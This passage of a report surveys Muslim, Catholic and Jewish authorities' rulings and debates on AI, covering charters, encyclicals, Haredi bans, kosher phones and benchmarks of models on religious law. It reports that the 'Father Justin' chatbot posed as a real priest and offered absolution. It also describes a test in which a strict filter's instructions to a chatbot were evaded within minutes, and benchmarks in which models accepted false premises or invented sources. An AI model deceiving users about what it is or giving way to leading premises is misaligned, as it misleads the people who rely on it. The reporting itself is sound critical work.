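The jurists also reviewed the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World, sponsored by ICESCO, the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization. ICESCO's executive council discussed an outline in December 2022, when the plan covered both AI and the metaverse, according to ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024). ICESCO (2024) announced the launch on 12 September 2024, jointly with the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA). ICESCO's 53 member states then approved the charter unanimously at a meeting in Tunisia, as Arab News reported in March 2025 in *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI*.

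ICESCO's director general, Salim al-Malik, had unusual influence in Doha. ICESCO (2025) reports that he was rapporteur of the AI session, chaired the committee that drafted its decisions, and presented the charter in his own speech. Scholars in the audience wanted the council to include the charter in its final recommendations and send it to all 57 member states of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, but the published recommendations do neither. The resolution only lists the charter among the documents the council had reviewed, along with old rulings on smart contracts and on praying behind a radio or television broadcast. The abstract of ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026) nevertheless describes the charter as widely endorsed by Islamic scholars. Some did praise it, but the council did not adopt it.

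Al-Malik said ICESCO had written the charter because existing international charters neglected the values of the Islamic world. But MEA Tech Watch's *SDAIA and ICESCO Move to Activate Riyadh Charter on AI* lists principles including fairness, privacy, security, reliability, safety, transparency and accountability, which also appear in most secular codes. Anything distinctively Islamic must be in how the charter explains and justifies them.

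The 53 approvals commit governments to principles, and it is up to each government to turn them into law. In December 2025 ICESCO and SDAIA signed a further agreement to adopt and implement the charter across the member states (ICESCO, 2025). They have also launched an AI index. A SDAIA spokesman quoted by Leaders MENA said it would turn the charter's principles into measurable indicators of countries' readiness and progress in adopting AI. The index may be useful, but a country can adopt AI quickly and still use it unfairly, so a good score would not show compliance with the charter.

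### Since Doha

The study of legal personality had not appeared by early December 2026, as far as public reports show. The council met again in Putrajaya, Malaysia. Ali reported that its committees were still drafting resolutions on 3 December, so that session may yet produce a ruling on AI.

The International Islamic University Malaysia organised a conference on AI with scholars from 31 countries and based its approach on the aims of Islamic law, according to Astro Awani's *UIAM anjur Persidangan Antarabangsa Fiqh Islam Ke-7* (2026). The papers from Doha also give some idea of how national fatwa offices reason. Shawki Allam, Egypt's state mufti until 2024, rejected legal capacity for AI and saw no room for fresh reasoning on the point, but wanted ethical standards and new fatwas. Al-Haddad, who compared AI to a riding animal, is Dubai's grand mufti, and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy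 (2026) lists him as present at its bureau's first meeting of the year. Both men wrote as scholars, however, and their papers don't bind their offices. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta has concentrated on the narrower issue of how muftis should use AI.

### From the Rome Call to *Antiqua et Nova*

On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations' food agency and Italy's innovation ministry signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. In January 2023 Abdallah bin Bayyah, who chairs the fatwa council of the United Arab Emirates, and Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Chief Rabbinate Council of Israel, also signed it. The Rome Call is not a ruling, and companies that break its principles face no formal penalty.

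Pope Francis made more specific demands in 2024. In his message for the World Day of Peace, he asked governments for a binding treaty on AI, and at the G7 summit in June he asked them to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

The doctrinal office and the Vatican's culture department then issued *Antiqua et Nova*, with the pope's approval, on 28 January 2025. It distinguishes between two meanings of "intelligence". Engineers use the word to describe a system's performance of tasks that people need intelligence to do. Human intelligence, the document argues, belongs to a whole person, who has a body, lives among others and seeks the truth. People who forget the difference may start to value one another for their output, which would harm the very young, the old and the disabled. The document concludes that only a human being can be a moral agent,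 so responsibility for an AI system's effects rests with those who design, run and use it.

Better AI would not refute this argument, because it does not depend on machines performing badly. A reader who believes that the mind is what the brain does would reject the argument's first step, and *Antiqua et Nova* gives philosophical and theological reasons for that step but no way to test it.

The rest of the document applies the argument to particular fields and is more concrete than Resolution 258. It says that decisions about a patient's treatment must stay with people, that employers should not use AI to deskill workers or keep them under automated surveillance, and that nobody should pass off an AI system as a person. The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* notes that *Antiqua et Nova* also warned against lethal autonomous weapons and called for several levels of society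 to share in regulating AI. Shared regulation follows the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, that a higher authority should not take over what a lower one can do.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV signed his first encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican published it on 25 May (*Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). *Rerum Novarum* responded to the industrial revolution by defending workers' rights to a living wage and to form associations. By choosing that anniversary, the pope placed AI in the Church's social teaching, alongside factories and wages, rather than with its rulings on individual medical acts such as IVF.

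The encyclical holds that technology is not evil but is never neutral. In *Laudato Si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment, Francis had argued that technology isn't neutral because its products shape how people live, and tend to do so in the interests of powerful groups. On this view, it isn't enough to say that AI is a tool people may use well or badly, because its makers have already made choices before anyone uses it.

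According to a Vatican summary, people can build a civilisation guided only by technology and progress, or one that puts the dignity of the person at the centre and treats technical progress as an instrument. Leo illustrates the choice with two biblical building projects, the Tower of Babel and the reconstruction of Jerusalem. The method, explained in the first chapter, is to interpret the present in the light of the Gospel, as the Second Vatican Council taught.

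Calling progress an "instrument" is consistent with calling it "never neutral". It is an instrument in the sense that it ranks below the good of persons, and it is not neutral because every instrument makes some actions easier than others.

Leo applies this to work, truth, power and war, which *Antiqua et Nova* had also discussed:

- **Work.** Catholic teaching values work as a way for people to develop and take part in society, as well as a source of income. If AI replaced most jobs, paying everyone an allowance would therefore meet only part of the objection.
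- **Truth.** *Antiqua et Nova* had warned that false images and recordings can mislead people even when nobody intends it, and that they gradually destroy the trust on which a society depends.
- **Power.** A few companies control the leading AI systems, and the Church doubts that they will serve everyone's good without public authority over them.
- **War.** Since Francis, popes have insisted that no machine should decide to take a human life.

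The encyclical has more authority than its predecessors, including *Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments issued. The commentary cited above treats the move to an encyclical as the main change, because AI now belongs to the core of papal social teaching. But an encyclical's practical judgements, such as which regulations would work, bind Catholics less strictly than its moral principles.

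The Vatican has also set up a new commission on AI, but its recommendations will not legally bind companies outside Vatican City.

### May the law make an AI system a person?

A legislature could grant an AI system legal personality, so that the system itself could own money, sign contracts and pay for the damage it did. So far, most opinion in both the Islamic and Catholic traditions is against this.

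Fiqh divides legal capacity into two kinds, which the Doha session set out in a resolution on mental illness. The first is the capacity to have rights and obligations, and the second is the capacity to act with legal effect, which requires understanding. For example, an infant can inherit property but can't sell it.

The eight Doha papers that concentrated on capacity agreed that AI cannot be answerable to God's law, because it lacks reason, free will and moral awareness. Most went no further, but Muhammad Akram Laldin of Malaysia set out three options: no capacity at all, a limited capacity for rights and obligations, and a capacity to act in certain contexts. Under the last two, the law might recognise AI's acts in managing property or carrying out automatic contracts, but never in matters that need intention or conscience. Badr al-Hasan al-Qasimi of India also cautiously raised the possibility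 of a legal entity for AI. Ashaari and colleagues conclude that most scholars reject AI as a legal subject, but only about a dozen of the 33 papers dealt with capacity or responsibility.

Modern jurists accept companies as legal persons even though companies, like AI systems, have no reason or conscience. Ashaari and colleagues reply that a company, unlike an AI system, represents human beings and has a structure that assigns responsibility to them. That is true today, but a legislature could supply the structure by requiring every AI system to have a registered owner and insurance. The comparison with companies would then be much harder to reject.

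Ashaari and colleagues also criticise most of the papers for not distinguishing systems built for a single task from more general ones. They regard general AI as philosophy and speculation about the future, and say that even if it were built, it would have no soul. Their view that general AI is speculative is already out of date, since AI systems now carry out long and varied tasks with little supervision. Their claim about the soul is stronger, because no engineering result could refute it.

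Leo's objection is more practical. On 30 October 2026 he told a meeting of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. He said many of the ethical principles are already known, but the institutions to put them into practice, especially international ones, are missing.

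The pope's warning does not depend on what AI is or how intelligent it is. If a company could transfer its riskiest work to a "person" with little money, victims would have nobody worth suing. A supporter of limited legal personality could answer that legislators know how to prevent such abuses, since laws already deal with similar ones by companies. The pope's argument therefore supports strict conditions at least as well as a complete ban. *Antiqua et Nova* provides the reason for a ban, since it says that only human beings can be moral agents.

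### Who advised whom

Physicians had sat with the jurists in the medical debates, but Ashaari and colleagues describe the people who wrote the Doha papers as jurists, muftis and academics in Islamic law. Technical advice reached the council at least partly through the charter, which SDAIA, a state AI agency, had helped to write. SDAIA has an interest in the spread of AI, much as transplant surgeons had an interest in the definition of death. Nobody pressed the council for a precise answer, perhaps because no patient's life depended on it this time.

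The Vatican has had closer contact with the industry. The Franciscan theologian Paolo Benanti advised Francis on AI, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, joined the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in 2024. Popes usually leave the presentation of an encyclical to cardinals, but Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas* himself. According to Wikipedia's article on the encyclical, AI experts attended, including Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. His presence doesn't show that he influenced the text, but a seat at such an event gives a company some respectability, whatever the pope has written about power.

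Technology executives and Vatican officials have also met privately for years at an annual gathering, the Minerva Dialogues. In spring 2026, according to the Washington Post, Anthropic invited Catholic and Protestant leaders to its headquarters to discuss the moral character of its AI model, Claude. In the medical cases, hospitals told clergy the facts and waited for a ruling, but Anthropic asked clergy about values and kept the decision for itself. The company can adopt the advice, ignore it or mention it in its publicity, and outsiders can't tell which it has done unless it publishes what it changed.

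### Could anyone check compliance?

No general statement on AI from Muslim or Catholic authorities is nearly as specific as the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's 1986 conditions for brain death, which were exact enough for an inspector to check whether a hospital met them.

| Document | One of its more specific demands | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Call (2020) | People must be able to understand how an AI system reaches its results | Nobody; signatories promise to comply |
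| Riyadh Charter (2024) | Fairness, privacy and safety, as general principles | ICESCO and SDAIA, through an index of whole countries |
| Resolution 258 (2025) | Proper documentation of AI's use | Nobody named |
| *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) | People, never a program, decide on a patient's treatment | Bishops, in Catholic hospitals |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) | The person comes before technical progress | Nobody named; too general to inspect |

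In December 2024 the government of Vatican City State issued guidelines on AI for its own offices. They forbid, among other things, harmful subliminal manipulation, and they reserve the interpretation of law to human judges. A five-member commission monitors compliance. No other Vatican text on AI has its own monitoring body, but these guidelines cover only a very small territory.

Resolution 258 would probably permit a hospital to use a program that ranks patients for scarce kidneys, because the purpose is lawful, the patients benefit and no religion is insulted. The hospital would have to protect patients' data and document how it uses the program. None of the resolution's six conditions requires a doctor to make the final choice, but *Antiqua et Nova* does. An inspector could test this by counting how often doctors depart from the program's ranking. If they never do, the program is making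 the decision, even if a doctor signs the form. The United States bishops could add this check to their health care directives. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy runs no hospitals, but a health ministry could add the check to the resolution's sixth condition, on documentation.

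## Jewish authorities on AI: bans, filters and permitted uses

Hasidic courts and the heads of many Haredi yeshivas (academies of Talmud study) have forbidden their followers to use AI or talk to it. Modern Orthodox, Conservative and Reform rabbis have mostly allowed it with conditions.

### The Haredi bans

One of the earliest bans came from Skver, a Hasidic community based in New Square, New York. In spring 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the 16 members of its rabbinical court signed a letter forbidding AI "in every way and form, even via phone", according to Shtetl's *Skver bans followers from using artificial intelligence* (2023). JTA's *Skver Hasidic movement bans use of artificial intelligence* reports that the signatories named OpenAI and compared AI to an internet with no filter, open to heresy and "all abominations".

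Other groups followed within weeks. Gold's *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology* reports that the leaders of Bobov, Bobov-45 and both branches of Satmar told their followers to keep away from AI. Two companies that filter the internet for Haredi customers blocked all AI websites until they could find a way to filter them. In June, 25 Haredi rabbis signed a joint proclamation against chatbots, according to the journal Sapir.

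By 2026 the rabbis also objected to conversing with AI. On 4 January Elya Ber Wachtfogel, who heads a yeshiva in South Fallsburg, New York, brought together leaders of yeshivas and Hasidic groups in Lakewood, New Jersey, a large Haredi centre. Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers* reports that they warned of addiction and emotionally deceptive "relationships", especially among the young. They called for a day of prayer and fasting, or half a day's fasting for people whose duties made a full fast too hard. On that day schools would set rules against calling or texting AI services and promote phones that block them.

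The fast would have added a seventh to the six communal fasts in the Jewish calendar. Nobody had announced a date when Keene described the meeting in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* One rabbi who attended told Keene that people who get used to a chatbot agreeing with them will not be able to cope with friction at home. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) adds that the outcome did not bind Haredim in general and that some other Haredi groups mocked it.

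Senior rabbis of Gur, a large Hasidic group centred in Israel, set a more precise rule in February 2026, according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). They forbade any "dialogue" with an AI system, even for work, including companies' AI customer service. They allowed some tools that only produce an output, such as an image, under the supervision of the group's own centre. In their letter, which the article quotes, they complained that many people had found "a new, available and convenient friend". The exception is consistent with that complaint, because people don't confide in image generators. These tools can still produce forbidden pictures, so the worry about content remains, which may be why Gur requires supervision.

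Aaron Teitelbaum, who heads one of Satmar's two branches (Tikvah, 2026), spoke about AI in May 2026 in a live broadcast to Satmar institutions around the world. He said families had once been able to keep computers, videos and smartphones out of the house, but that AI could reach any phone they owned. He ordered anyone who knew of a person with a connection to AI to report it to the institution's administration, and said that whoever kept silent "bears the sin" (Israel National News).

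### Why a correct answer may still be wrong

The Lakewood rabbis also argued from *ameilut*, or toil. Rashi read the biblical command to walk in God's statutes as a command to toil in Torah study. On this view study is a religious act in itself, like prayer, and its value lies partly in the effort. A man who has a chatbot write his talk for the Sabbath table may end up with a good talk, but he has skipped the toil the commandment requires. A Haredi leader told Keene that he wants people to open the book, find a question and work out an answer. He added that two Jews who study together connect the divine spark in each, which a machine cannot do.

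A perfect filter would remove heretical content but would not answer the argument that religious study requires toil, and a more accurate model would increase the temptation to skip that work. The argument covers only religious study, so it gives no reason to stop a bookkeeper from using AI. It is also hard to limit to AI, because printed collections of sermons and searchable libraries save effort too. A defender could reply that those tools still leave the reader to choose a text and understand it.

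### The stadium and the filter

The communities that ban AI also opposed the internet. In May 2012 about 40,000 Haredi men filled Citi Field, a baseball stadium in New York, to hear rabbis condemn it. Ayala Fader, an anthropologist who studies technology among Haredim, told Keene that the leaders first wanted a total ban but quickly saw that it was impossible. They settled for filters, and businesses began selling devices with filtered internet access or no browser.

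Schools do much of the enforcement. Shtetl cites a 2015 newspaper report that Skver yeshivas made parents accept rules, including a ban on phones without web filters, or risk having their children expelled. The rallies also continued, and JTA reports that in June 2022 speakers at two large gatherings urged Hasidic women to give up smartphones and use a filtered internet only when they had to.

Online trade, however, suits Haredi families well because men can do business anonymously and women can work from home. Haredi leaders acknowledged to Keene that AI would become an unavoidable part of it. Some rabbis therefore try to separate use for work from other uses. At a rally in Tiberias on 4 August 2026, reported by the Hebrew news site Arutz Sheva, Pinchas Erlanger ruled that even a person with permission to use filtered internet for work may not use it to read news, shop or find entertainment.

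### How a kosher phone works, and how AI gets round it

In Israel a "kosher" phone lacks social media, text messaging and most other apps, and runs on a line supervised by the Rabbinic Committee for Communications. The Times of Israel's *Despite Haredi ire, minister OKs full number mobility on kosher phone lines* explains that these numbers have distinctive digits after the company's prefix. Anyone who receives a call can see whether the caller has an approved line, and a school can check on parents by the numbers they use.

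In 2022 the communications minister, Yoaz Hendel, told phone companies to let adult customers keep a kosher number when they moved to a smartphone, so the number would no longer have shown that its owner used a kosher phone. Many rabbis fought the plan, and some protests in Jerusalem turned violent. In July 2024 the Knesset passed a law that stops customers from taking a kosher number to an ordinary phone. About 600,000 people are under the committee, according to the Jerusalem Post. Haredi politicians said the law protected an arrangement that people join by choice. Opponents said it would help the committee put pressure on those who leave, and government economists feared a monopoly and higher prices. As with brain death in 2008, the Knesset gave a rabbinic standard legal support, though this time it protected a system for one community instead of setting a rule for every hospital.

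AI phone lines bypass the restrictions on kosher phones because they don't require the phone to have internet access. The user makes an ordinary call and asks a question, and computers at the other end pass it to an AI model and read out the reply. Other services offer the same access by text message to phones that can send texts.

The only option left to the rabbis is to block the number. The Israeli committee can do this, but American rabbis have no equivalent mechanism, which Israel National News gives as the reason for the alarm in Lakewood. Each new line also has to be blocked.

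The restrictions on approved phones can also fail. In September 2026, students at the Hebron Yeshiva in Jerusalem who were trying to download Torah lectures found that adding a second user to their approved phones removed every restriction. According to The Yeshiva World's *YESHIVA SHOCK* (2026), the yeshiva had made each student leave a cheque for 1,500 shekels against deliberate tampering. It had introduced the approved phones to replace "kosher Xiaomi" devices, which can look like approved phones but work as full smartphones.

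### Use despite the bans

The most detailed evidence on what filters let through comes from the Israeli news organisation Shomrim. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) describes a test at a public computer centre in Bnei Brak, a mostly Haredi city, on computers with the strictest kind of filter. Such filters used to limit which sites a person could open. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so there is no fixed page to block. The filtering company instead gives the AI system instructions about what to avoid.

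The testers got past these instructions within minutes. When they wrote as a yeshiva student who thought he was attracted to men, the model warned him about conversion therapy and told him how to reach support groups. When they wrote as a student with doubts about the Haredi exemption from military service, it encouraged him to enlist and gave contact details. The test shows that a determined user can get around one strict filter, but not how many users try.

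Interviews give some idea of how religious Jews use AI. David, a 32-year-old from a conservative Haredi community, told Spiriton that almost everyone there had internet access and consulted ChatGPT, usually through a filter. Some of his friends had removed their stricter filters because these made AI useless for work. He described a meeting at which a leading rabbi conceded that banning the internet was no longer possible. Binyamin Chuta, a Sephardi rabbi who strongly opposes AI, said two of his own daughters use it in their jobs, in graphic design and accounting. Chuta had also met a man whose wife had not spoken to him for four months and confided in an AI system instead.

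Malki, 21, had left a Hasidic community about a year earlier. She said she could not imagine leaving without AI, which answered questions she was afraid to ask anyone. This is the outcome the rabbis fear most. However, Shomrim interviewed few people, and those who have left or disagree may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

An informal survey in 2025 by Ruth Tsuria, a researcher at Seton Hall University, found that 94 per cent of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week. Two thirds asked it about halakha, according to the Russian-language news site NEWSru.co.il, which was summarising a Times of Israel report. The exact figure is unreliable, since the Haredim who avoid technology most strictly are probably the hardest to survey, but other evidence suggests that use is common. The founder of Technology Awareness Group, which installs filters for Haredi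 customers, admitted that it could not yet control AI effectively. In *Our Alternative To AI*, a columnist in the Haredi newspaper Yated Ne'eman wrote that rabbis now hear questions that begin "ChatGPT says".

People may also appear to follow the rules in public while using smartphones in private. In August 2026 the president of Israel's Supreme Court, Yitzchak Amit, said during a hearing that a significant share of Haredim carry two phones, a kosher one "for show" and a smartphone. The Yeshiva World's *Arrogance:” Shas Party Slams Justice Amit Over Remarks About Kosher Phones* (2026) quotes the commentator Suri Roth, who replied that Amit was generalising from a joke, and that many second phones are filtered devices for a single purpose such as WhatsApp. Neither Amit nor Roth gave figures.

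### Modern Orthodox rabbis: teach people to use it

Gil Student, an editor at the Orthodox Union, the main American organisation of Modern Orthodox synagogues, thinks AI bans work for some communities but would fail in his own. In an interview published by the Rabbinical Alliance of America (2026), he suggested that teaching children to use AI probably falls under a parent's duty to teach them how to earn a living. He accepts part of the Haredi case, since he wants AI to be filtered and says people must not hand over their thinking to a machine. He would teach children to write with AI instead of letting it write for them. The Orthodox Union's own AI study app has drawn criticism from within Modern Orthodoxy, mostly over whether AI should have any part in deciding halakha.

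Some congregational rabbis have made similar rules for themselves. Jewish Action's *When Rabbis Meet AI* describes how Yitzi Genack, a rabbi in Pittsburgh, asked an AI system for sources and received a paragraph from Moshe Feinstein's collected responsa with an exact citation. When he checked the volume, he found that the passage did not exist. He still uses AI for formal letters, but not for sermons. Menachem Penner, who runs the Rabbinical Council of America, is more permissive. He would let a rabbi who must rush to a hospital use AI to start preparing a wedding-week talk, then check every source. He proposes judging such use by what the rabbi does with the saved time. That only partly answers the argument from toil, since the rabbi does a different good deed but still skips some of the study.

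Jason Weiner, a rabbi at a Los Angeles hospital, raises the possibility in Jewish Action's *AI in Medicine* that doctors may be obliged to use AI, because halakha requires health workers to save life and give the best care they can. If an AI system finds cancers that doctors miss, the duty to save life, which overrides the Sabbath, would be a strong reason to use it.

Israel's state-religious schools have also chosen guided use. In a January 2025 document, the state-religious school administration committed to sensible use of AI tools, with content that suits religious education. Yosef Zvi Rimon, a prominent Religious Zionist rabbi, wrote rules on chatbots for the Education Ministry. He starts from the belief that God made a world meant to develop, and warns that the same tools can do great personal, social and religious harm.

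### Conservative and Reform responsa

The fullest formal ruling predates ChatGPT. On 19 June 2019, the Conservative movement's law committee approved a responsum by Daniel Nevins by 18 votes to none. The responsum, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019), answers three questions.

**Sabbath work.** Jews should not ask a smart machine to do forbidden work on the Sabbath, except for reasons such as illness, human dignity or the needs of a commandment. Nevins considers this a minor offence at most. They may set the machine beforehand if doing so does not spoil the character of the day. For example, a family may program the heating on Friday but should not tell a voice assistant to turn it up on Saturday, unless someone is ill.

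Nevins holds that only humans may make life-and-death decisions. For self-driving cars, he starts from a Talmudic case of two travellers with enough water for one, in which Rabbi Akiva ruled that the life of the water's owner comes first. He adds Rava's ruling that a man must let himself be killed rather than murder someone else, because nobody can claim that his own blood is redder. Nevins concludes that a car should first try to avoid harming anyone, and then accept damage to property to prevent a death. If a death is unavoidable, the car should protect its own passengers but never deliberately kill.

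Nevins lets a machine act without consulting a human when the delay would itself endanger life, as when a car is about to crash. He makes no such exception for weapons that target people, though he accepts automatic defences against missiles. Halakha lets a person kill an attacker only if lesser force would not stop him, and Nevins insists that a human make that judgement. Pope Francis made a similar demand about weapons five years later.

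**Ritual and personhood.** The Talmud allows an elephant or a monkey to carry the food that marks a Sabbath boundary, as long as a person receives it and completes the act. By analogy, a robot may bring a prayer book to someone who cannot walk, but it cannot pray for him. Nevins also draws on rabbinic debate about the golem, an artificial man in Jewish legend. Zvi Ashkenazi, a rabbi of the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, asked whether a golem could count towards the ten people needed for public prayer. He decided it could not, because a Talmudic sage had once returned such a creature to dust, and would not have done so if it could be counted.

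Ashkenazi's son Jacob Emden gave a different reason, that the golem could not speak and apparently could not reason, which applies much less to today's AI systems. Nevins argued instead that machines cannot feel, accept responsibility or understand what an act means, and he concluded that they do not become people, let alone Jews. He later admitted in *Thinking about AI*, published in New Jersey Jewish News, that the new language models had surprised even those who had studied the subject for years.

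A rabbi in Palm Beach asked the Reform movement's committee whether he could take credit for poems that he produced with AI for services. CCAR's *Artificial Intelligence and Authorship* compares him to a homeowner who hires a contractor and then claims to have built the house himself. The rabbi may use the poems, but hiding the AI's part would be deception, which Jewish law forbids. He should use a phrase such as "I created this poem using AI". If a congregation knows to ask about AI use, this is one of the easiest of these permissions to check.

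### Training the rabbis

Zvika Krieger, a California rabbi who advises AI companies, said that most Jewish leaders know little about AI and that discussion of it can feel like "the blind leading the blind" (Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026)).

The Zomet Institute, an Israeli centre that works on halakha and technology, has begun to train rabbis. Amar (2026) reported in July, in *איך פוסקים הלכה על AI*, that the first class had completed the institute's course "Halakha and Technology for Rabbis". The graduates were working rabbis from across the religious and Haredi public. Their teachers included the institute's posek, Yaakov Ariel, and Rimon, who chairs its board.

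Most of the syllabus concerned electricity on the Sabbath, sensors, smart homes, and equipment in hospitals and hotels. AI and self-driving cars appeared as future issues. The course aimed to let rabbis handle such questions themselves, with an understanding of both the law and the technology. In 1986 the Chief Rabbinate needed physicians trained in halakha to interpret brain death for it. Zomet is instead teaching rabbis the technical side, and if the training is good enough, they will depend less on experts from the companies that sell the devices. Ariel told the graduates that many more rabbis will have to specialise in technology because it is advancing so fast.

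## Whether an AI system may give religious rulings

AI is the first technology covered in this report that can do part of the religious authorities' own work. Ventilators raised questions for those authorities to answer, such as whether a family may switch one off. With AI, a Muslim can ask a chatbot whether his fast is valid, and a Jew can ask one whether her pan is still kosher, without speaking to a scholar.

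Aharon Harel, the rabbi who heads the Moriah Yeshiva, divides the work of giving religious rulings into four areas: giving information, deciding between opinions, applying the law to a case, and developing new rulings. *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026) reports that Harel finds AI useful for giving information if he checks the sources in the books themselves. He refuses to let it decide between opinions. On complex cases and new questions, he thinks it can supply a starting point for discussion but not the ruling.

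### A research tool, but not a mufti

Muslim authorities have taken a similar position. On 23 and 24 November 2026 the Diyanet, Turkey's state religious authority, hosted a consultation of fatwa boards in Istanbul. The 100 representatives came from 52 countries and included ministers of religious affairs and national muftis, according to Malatya Haber's *Uluslararası Fetva Kurulları İstişare Toplantısı* (2026). Their closing declaration, quoted in Yeni Asya's *Haktan yana durun* (2026), allows Muslims to use AI applications for research but not to treat them as fatwa authorities. Its stated reasons are that the applications lack the methods of ijtihad and fatwa-giving, knowledge of context, and human responsibility. The declaration binds no government, but few statements on AI have had the support of so many official muftis.

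Mustafa Abdel-Karim, who sits on the senior advisory committee of Egypt's grand mufti, had explained the position more fully on television in July. The Egyptian news site Veto reports that he warned of chatbots attributing opinions to scholars who never held them. He added that a chatbot could report jurists' opinions correctly and still be unfit to choose among them, because the proper fatwa depends on the circumstances of the person asking and can differ between two people who ask the same question.

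Harel's objections also go beyond errors. He told his students that he tries something with AI almost every day because "it gets half the things right". But it had referred him to responsa that do not exist, with believable titles and page references, and he found invented material almost every time he asked a complex question. He discussed two articles in the Torah journal *Techumin*, one rejecting AI as a halakhic authority and the other considering what it might become. Both authors agree that nobody should rely on it for rulings now.

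Catholic rulings come from one hierarchy, so a chatbot that accurately repeats the Church's teaching adds nothing to it. The best-known assistant built on Church documents is probably Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023. It cites its sources, but a user still has to know that an encyclical calls for more assent than a speech.

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends the faith, released a chatbot called "Father Justin" that looked like a priest. Within days the organisation dropped the priest character, after users reported that it had presented itself as a real priest and offered absolution. Under canon law only a priest can absolve, so better software could not have done so either. Leo XIV has refused to authorise an AI version of himself that would hold audiences, and in February 2026 he told the priests of Rome not to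 have AI write their homilies. *Antiqua et Nova* had already warned that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak.

### How accurate the answers are

In October 2024 Sevim Ünal put 20 questions about worship to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot and compared their answers with the published rulings of the Diyanet's highest board. The questions included whether a tattooed person's prayer is valid and which place's sunset an airline passenger should go by when breaking a fast. In *İbadetlerle İlgili Fetvalar ve Yapay Zekâ Uygulamaları* (Ünal, 2024), she reports that the systems mostly agreed with the board on basic rules but made mistakes on details and contradicted one another. Their answers were closest to the board's on prayer and differed most on animal sacrifice.

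*Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), a later and larger study, introduced FiqhQA, a set of questions sorted by the four main Sunni schools of law. Every model it tested did worse in Arabic, the language of most of the sources. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but Gemini and Fanar were better at declining to answer when they were likely to be wrong. Declining leaves more questions unanswered, but a believer who gets no answer can still ask a mufti, while one who gets a confident wrong answer probably won't.

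*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on material from 38 legal texts and seven schools, three of them Shia. The best model invented material in about a fifth of its answers. The models did worst on tasks of moderate difficulty where exact wording matters, such as listing the conditions of a valid contract. They did better on some harder tasks, where a long, general argument could earn credit. This is a problem for users, who cannot tell from a fluent answer that a simple list may be wrong.

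Elmahjub and colleagues also asked the models questions that rested on false assumptions. Six of the nine models accepted the assumptions more than 40 per cent of the time, and the worst did so 86 per cent of the time. People who consult a mufti often have part of the law wrong, so correcting the question is a large part of his job.

The highest scores come from *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models with multiple-choice questions on the Quran, hadith and fiqh. Random guessing would get a quarter of them right. The fiqh questions come from an encyclopaedia of the four Sunni schools, and a professor at al-Azhar approved 207 of the 213 he checked.

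The most recent test for Jewish law is HalachaBench, which uses the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's ordination exams. According to the Israeli news site Kipa, two engineers took 60 questions from five papers set in autumn 2026, on subjects including marriage, ritual baths and blessings. They gave each model each question three times to check consistency, and allowed no access to books or the internet. The models could not have memorised the answers, because the Rabbinate published the questions after the models were trained. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 79.7 points out of 100, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 73.3. Most downloadable models scored far lower.

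| Test | Questions | Best result | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiqhQA (*Sacred or Synthetic?*) | 960, on worship in four Sunni schools | 46% in English, 28% in Arabic | An AI judge |
| IslamicLegalBench (Elmahjub and colleagues) | 718, from seven schools | 68% | Human experts and an AI judge |
| IslamicMMLU (Abdelaal and colleagues) | 10,013, multiple choice | 94% | One professor, for a sample of the fiqh questions |
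| HalachaBench (Kipa) | 60, from rabbinic exams | 79.7 out of 100 | An AI judge; no rabbi |

These results do not form a trend, since the tests differ in difficulty and format. The three Islamic tests also used older models than HalachaBench did, so today's best systems would probably do better on them.

A weakness of HalachaBench is that two of the models it tested also helped grade the exams. The Rabbinate publishes no official answers, so Fable 5.1, which ranked first, wrote the marking guides, and GPT-6 Astra, which ranked second, marked the exams. Other models reviewed the guides, and the engineers checked about 2,000 citations against Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. That should catch invented sources, but not a misreading that several models share. The engineers call the results preliminary and unfit as a basis for rulings.

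The marking may also favour long answers. In NEWSru.co.il's *Авторы проекта HalachaBench рассказали о том, как ИИ проходил экзамен на раввина* (2026), the engineers explain that an older OpenAI model beat a newer one because its answers were fuller. Rewarding fuller answers makes sense in an exam, where a candidate has to show his knowledge, but not necessarily in a ruling. In Ünal's comparison, the Diyanet's rulings averaged 79 words and Gemini's answers 276.

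Avraham Stav, a rabbi whom Kipa quotes, called the project fascinating but wanted to know how the models would do with access to books and the internet. They would probably do better but would still make mistakes. Elmahjub and colleagues cite a study of American legal research tools in which two products that searched real documents invented material in 17 and 33 per cent of their answers, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4 alone.

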